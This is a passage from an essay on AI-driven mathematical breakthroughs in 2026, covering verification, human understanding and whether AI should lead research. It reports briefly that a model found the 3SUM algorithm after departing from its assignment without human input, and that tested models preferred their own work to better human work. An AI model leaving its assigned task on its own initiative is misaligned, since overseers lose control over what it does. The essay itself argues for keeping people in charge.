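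The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran it through several independent checkers, some of which have themselves been proven never to accept a false proof. They also had to confirm that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. The Fields medallist James Maynard had warned, before the result was in, that a program could flawlessly check a proof of the wrong statement. Only someone who knows what Riemann meant can tell whether the statement is the right one.

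Lean partly resolves the worry about trusting an oracle. Anyone with a computer can check every step of the proof without trusting Claude, so the proof is, in Negarestani's terms, open to correction. But the check doesn't give people an explanation they can follow. They know that the hypothesis is true but not why, much as the student knew about the odd numbers before she drew the dots.

Checking was less thorough elsewhere. Only 127 of OpenAI's 372 solutions came with Lean proofs. OpenAI's authors later withdrew three of the 722 papers, all without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. The 3SUM paper's two authors worked through the argument themselves, and Anthropic had a model check the main results in Lean only after they had finished writing the paper.

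### Making the results intelligible

Alman and Vassilevska Williams confirmed that the algorithm worked. They also presented it differently, replaced one part with known methods, and wrote the central section for readers outside the field. They extended it to a setting in which a computer prepares the tables in advance and then looks up single entries quickly. They and Claude also found slightly faster algorithms, but left them out because they were much more complicated. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared before the month was over.

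Earlier human work also made the discovery far more valuable. For decades, researchers had shown that a faster solution to 3SUM or the shortest-routes problem would lead to faster solutions to many other problems. They meant this as evidence that all of these problems were hard. Once Claude supplied the new algorithm, people could use the same proofs to derive dozens more, including algorithms for comparing tree-shaped structures such as folded RNA molecules and for packing a knapsack with the most valuable items.

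The paper also identifies questions that remain open, such as whether a computer can quickly decide if any three of *n* points lie on a straight line. Researchers used to think it couldn't, because the problem is at least as hard as 3SUM, but that is no longer a reason to think so. Two people understood the result well enough to see which questions it had reopened.

Nobody can yet do the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge admits to not understanding all of the proof, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions an area of symmetrical functions in particular. In *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), Conrad criticises Alpöge for releasing a proof without understanding it. The criticism would be stronger if the proof might have been wrong, because then other people would have wasted months on it. Since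 it is right, releasing it early let more people start trying to understand it. Alpöge expects them to simplify it massively, perhaps immediately.

There are some grounds for optimism. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in the plane that had stood since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week and used it to disprove another major conjecture, so they clearly understood it.

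Another case is a 2008 conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that David Turturean, a researcher at the company Physical Superintelligence, gave the problem to an AI system, which found a proof on the third day. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson accepts the proof but doesn't fully understand it, although leading researchers have explained it. The gap in understanding here is between one expert and others, which mathematicians are used to.

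A backlog of unread results is a more immediate danger than a truth nobody could ever grasp. Many of OpenAI's papers are over a hundred pages long, and experts expect to need years to work out what is in them. Aaronson wrote in November that Yupan Liu's AI-assisted proof about quantum computation would have been one of the top results of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten it a few days after it appeared. If machines keep producing results faster than people can absorb them, most will go unread, even if Deutsch is right that people could understand every one.

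AI could help with the backlog, since it can write both proofs and explanations. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to help with their writing and figures. A good explanation still has to suit its reader, and people are the best judges of whether they have understood something, though they can be wrong, as when a student thinks they have followed a lecture but can't do the exercises.

### The same models at ordinary research

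Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

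GPT-6.2 Astra is the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm, and Turturean's system used an Anthropic model from the Fable 5.2 generation. The contrast therefore probably has more to do with the tasks than with a gap between secret and public models. A famous open problem comes with an exact question and a clear test of success, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. A researcher writing a report on the AI industry has to decide what is worth finding out and when the answer is good enough, and no program can check those decisions.

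Epoch AI is one organisation with its own standards, and its tasks may have depended on knowledge that its staff had and the models lacked. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Reusing existing ideas is also not always a weakness, since the 3SUM algorithm reused Schönhage's and Coppersmith's. But the models' failure to pick out key findings matters for anyone who wants AI to become the subject of thought, because that role requires judging answers as well as producing them. A mind that prefers its own work to better work by somebody else would be a poor judge, though people do this too. These results are from November 2026, and newer models may do better.

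### What mathematicians want from mathematics

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the flow of fluids. Twenty-eight Fields medallists then published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", which more than 8,000 colleagues have signed. They warned that companies which use open problems to test their models could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues similarly in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, but that solutions matter only as a proxy for new understanding. On this view, OpenAI received the credit without producing the understanding it is meant to reward.

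In a statement that Woit reproduces in *End of Civilization News*, the medallist Peter Scholze says that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics". He avoids using AI even to think over his own ideas. If Scholze is right about the goal, AI can't take over mathematics, just as a machine can't practise the piano for someone. But this conclusion depends on how he defines the goal. An engineer who needs to know whether a bridge will stand wants the right answer and cares little whether a human found it.

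Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, argues that mathematicians pose problems because they make interesting journeys, and that AI models "just skip to the end". People who struggle with a problem often discover useful things they weren't looking for. That is a better argument than Scholze's against leaving everything to machines, because even the engineer benefits from those discoveries. It is weaker as a complaint about these particular results, because mathematicians can still make the journey after they know where it leads, and they have already made parts of it with the unit distance problem and 3SUM. But knowing the answer may take away much of the fun and some of the reason to try.

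Others welcome the change or have mixed feelings. Abhishek Saha, of Queen Mary University of London, wrote on X that working with AI made him feel like a conductor instead of the whole orchestra. Timothy Gowers, another medallist, predicted in 2000 that computers would do the boring parts of mathematics during a golden age, and much more in the age after it. A model has now twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, which he found "not particularly pleasant". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard is "super excited" about the Riemann proof but finds it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

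Feelings like these aren't evidence that human minds can't keep up, but they aren't mere vanity either. Someone who loves climbing may be sorry to find a cable car at the summit, even if the view is the same. She would have a more serious complaint if young people stopped learning to climb. The Week reports a widespread fear that AI will put talented people off mathematics and that the field will lose a whole generation. Fewer people could then explain the machines' results.

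### Discovery and leadership

By the end of 2026, AI led mathematical discovery in the sense that it found many of the most important new ideas. This supports the forecast that AI will overtake human thought, at least in mathematics. It also partly supports the claim that AI would understand more, since Claude could steer an argument through areas that Alpöge had not mastered. Both results are possible even if humans can understand every truth.

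To conclude from this that AI should lead, one still needs the premise missing from the four-step argument, that human leadership holds understanding back. These results count against that premise, because mathematics advanced faster than ever while people picked the problems, paid for the computers and decided what to publish. The AI systems made their discoveries while working for people, much as an adviser would.

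A defender of AI leadership might answer that this arrangement still wastes most of what AI could do. The model found the 3SUM algorithm when it departed from its assignment during a session with no human input. An AI that chose all its own problems might make discoveries that no company would think to fund. That is possible, and people could let an AI try it without putting it in charge of anything else.

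The answer also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as more understanding. Alman and Vassilevska Williams published the simpler algorithm and left out the faster ones because they wanted people to be able to follow it. An AI writing only for other AIs might have published the fastest one instead. Both choices are mathematically sound, but they serve different readers, and which readers matter more is not a mathematical question.

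Mathematics is also unusually safe to delegate. The Lean community could accept a proof that nobody understood because a short, well-tested program had checked each step. No such program can check a decision to close a hospital or start a war, so the people affected would have to judge the reasons themselves or trust whoever made the decision.
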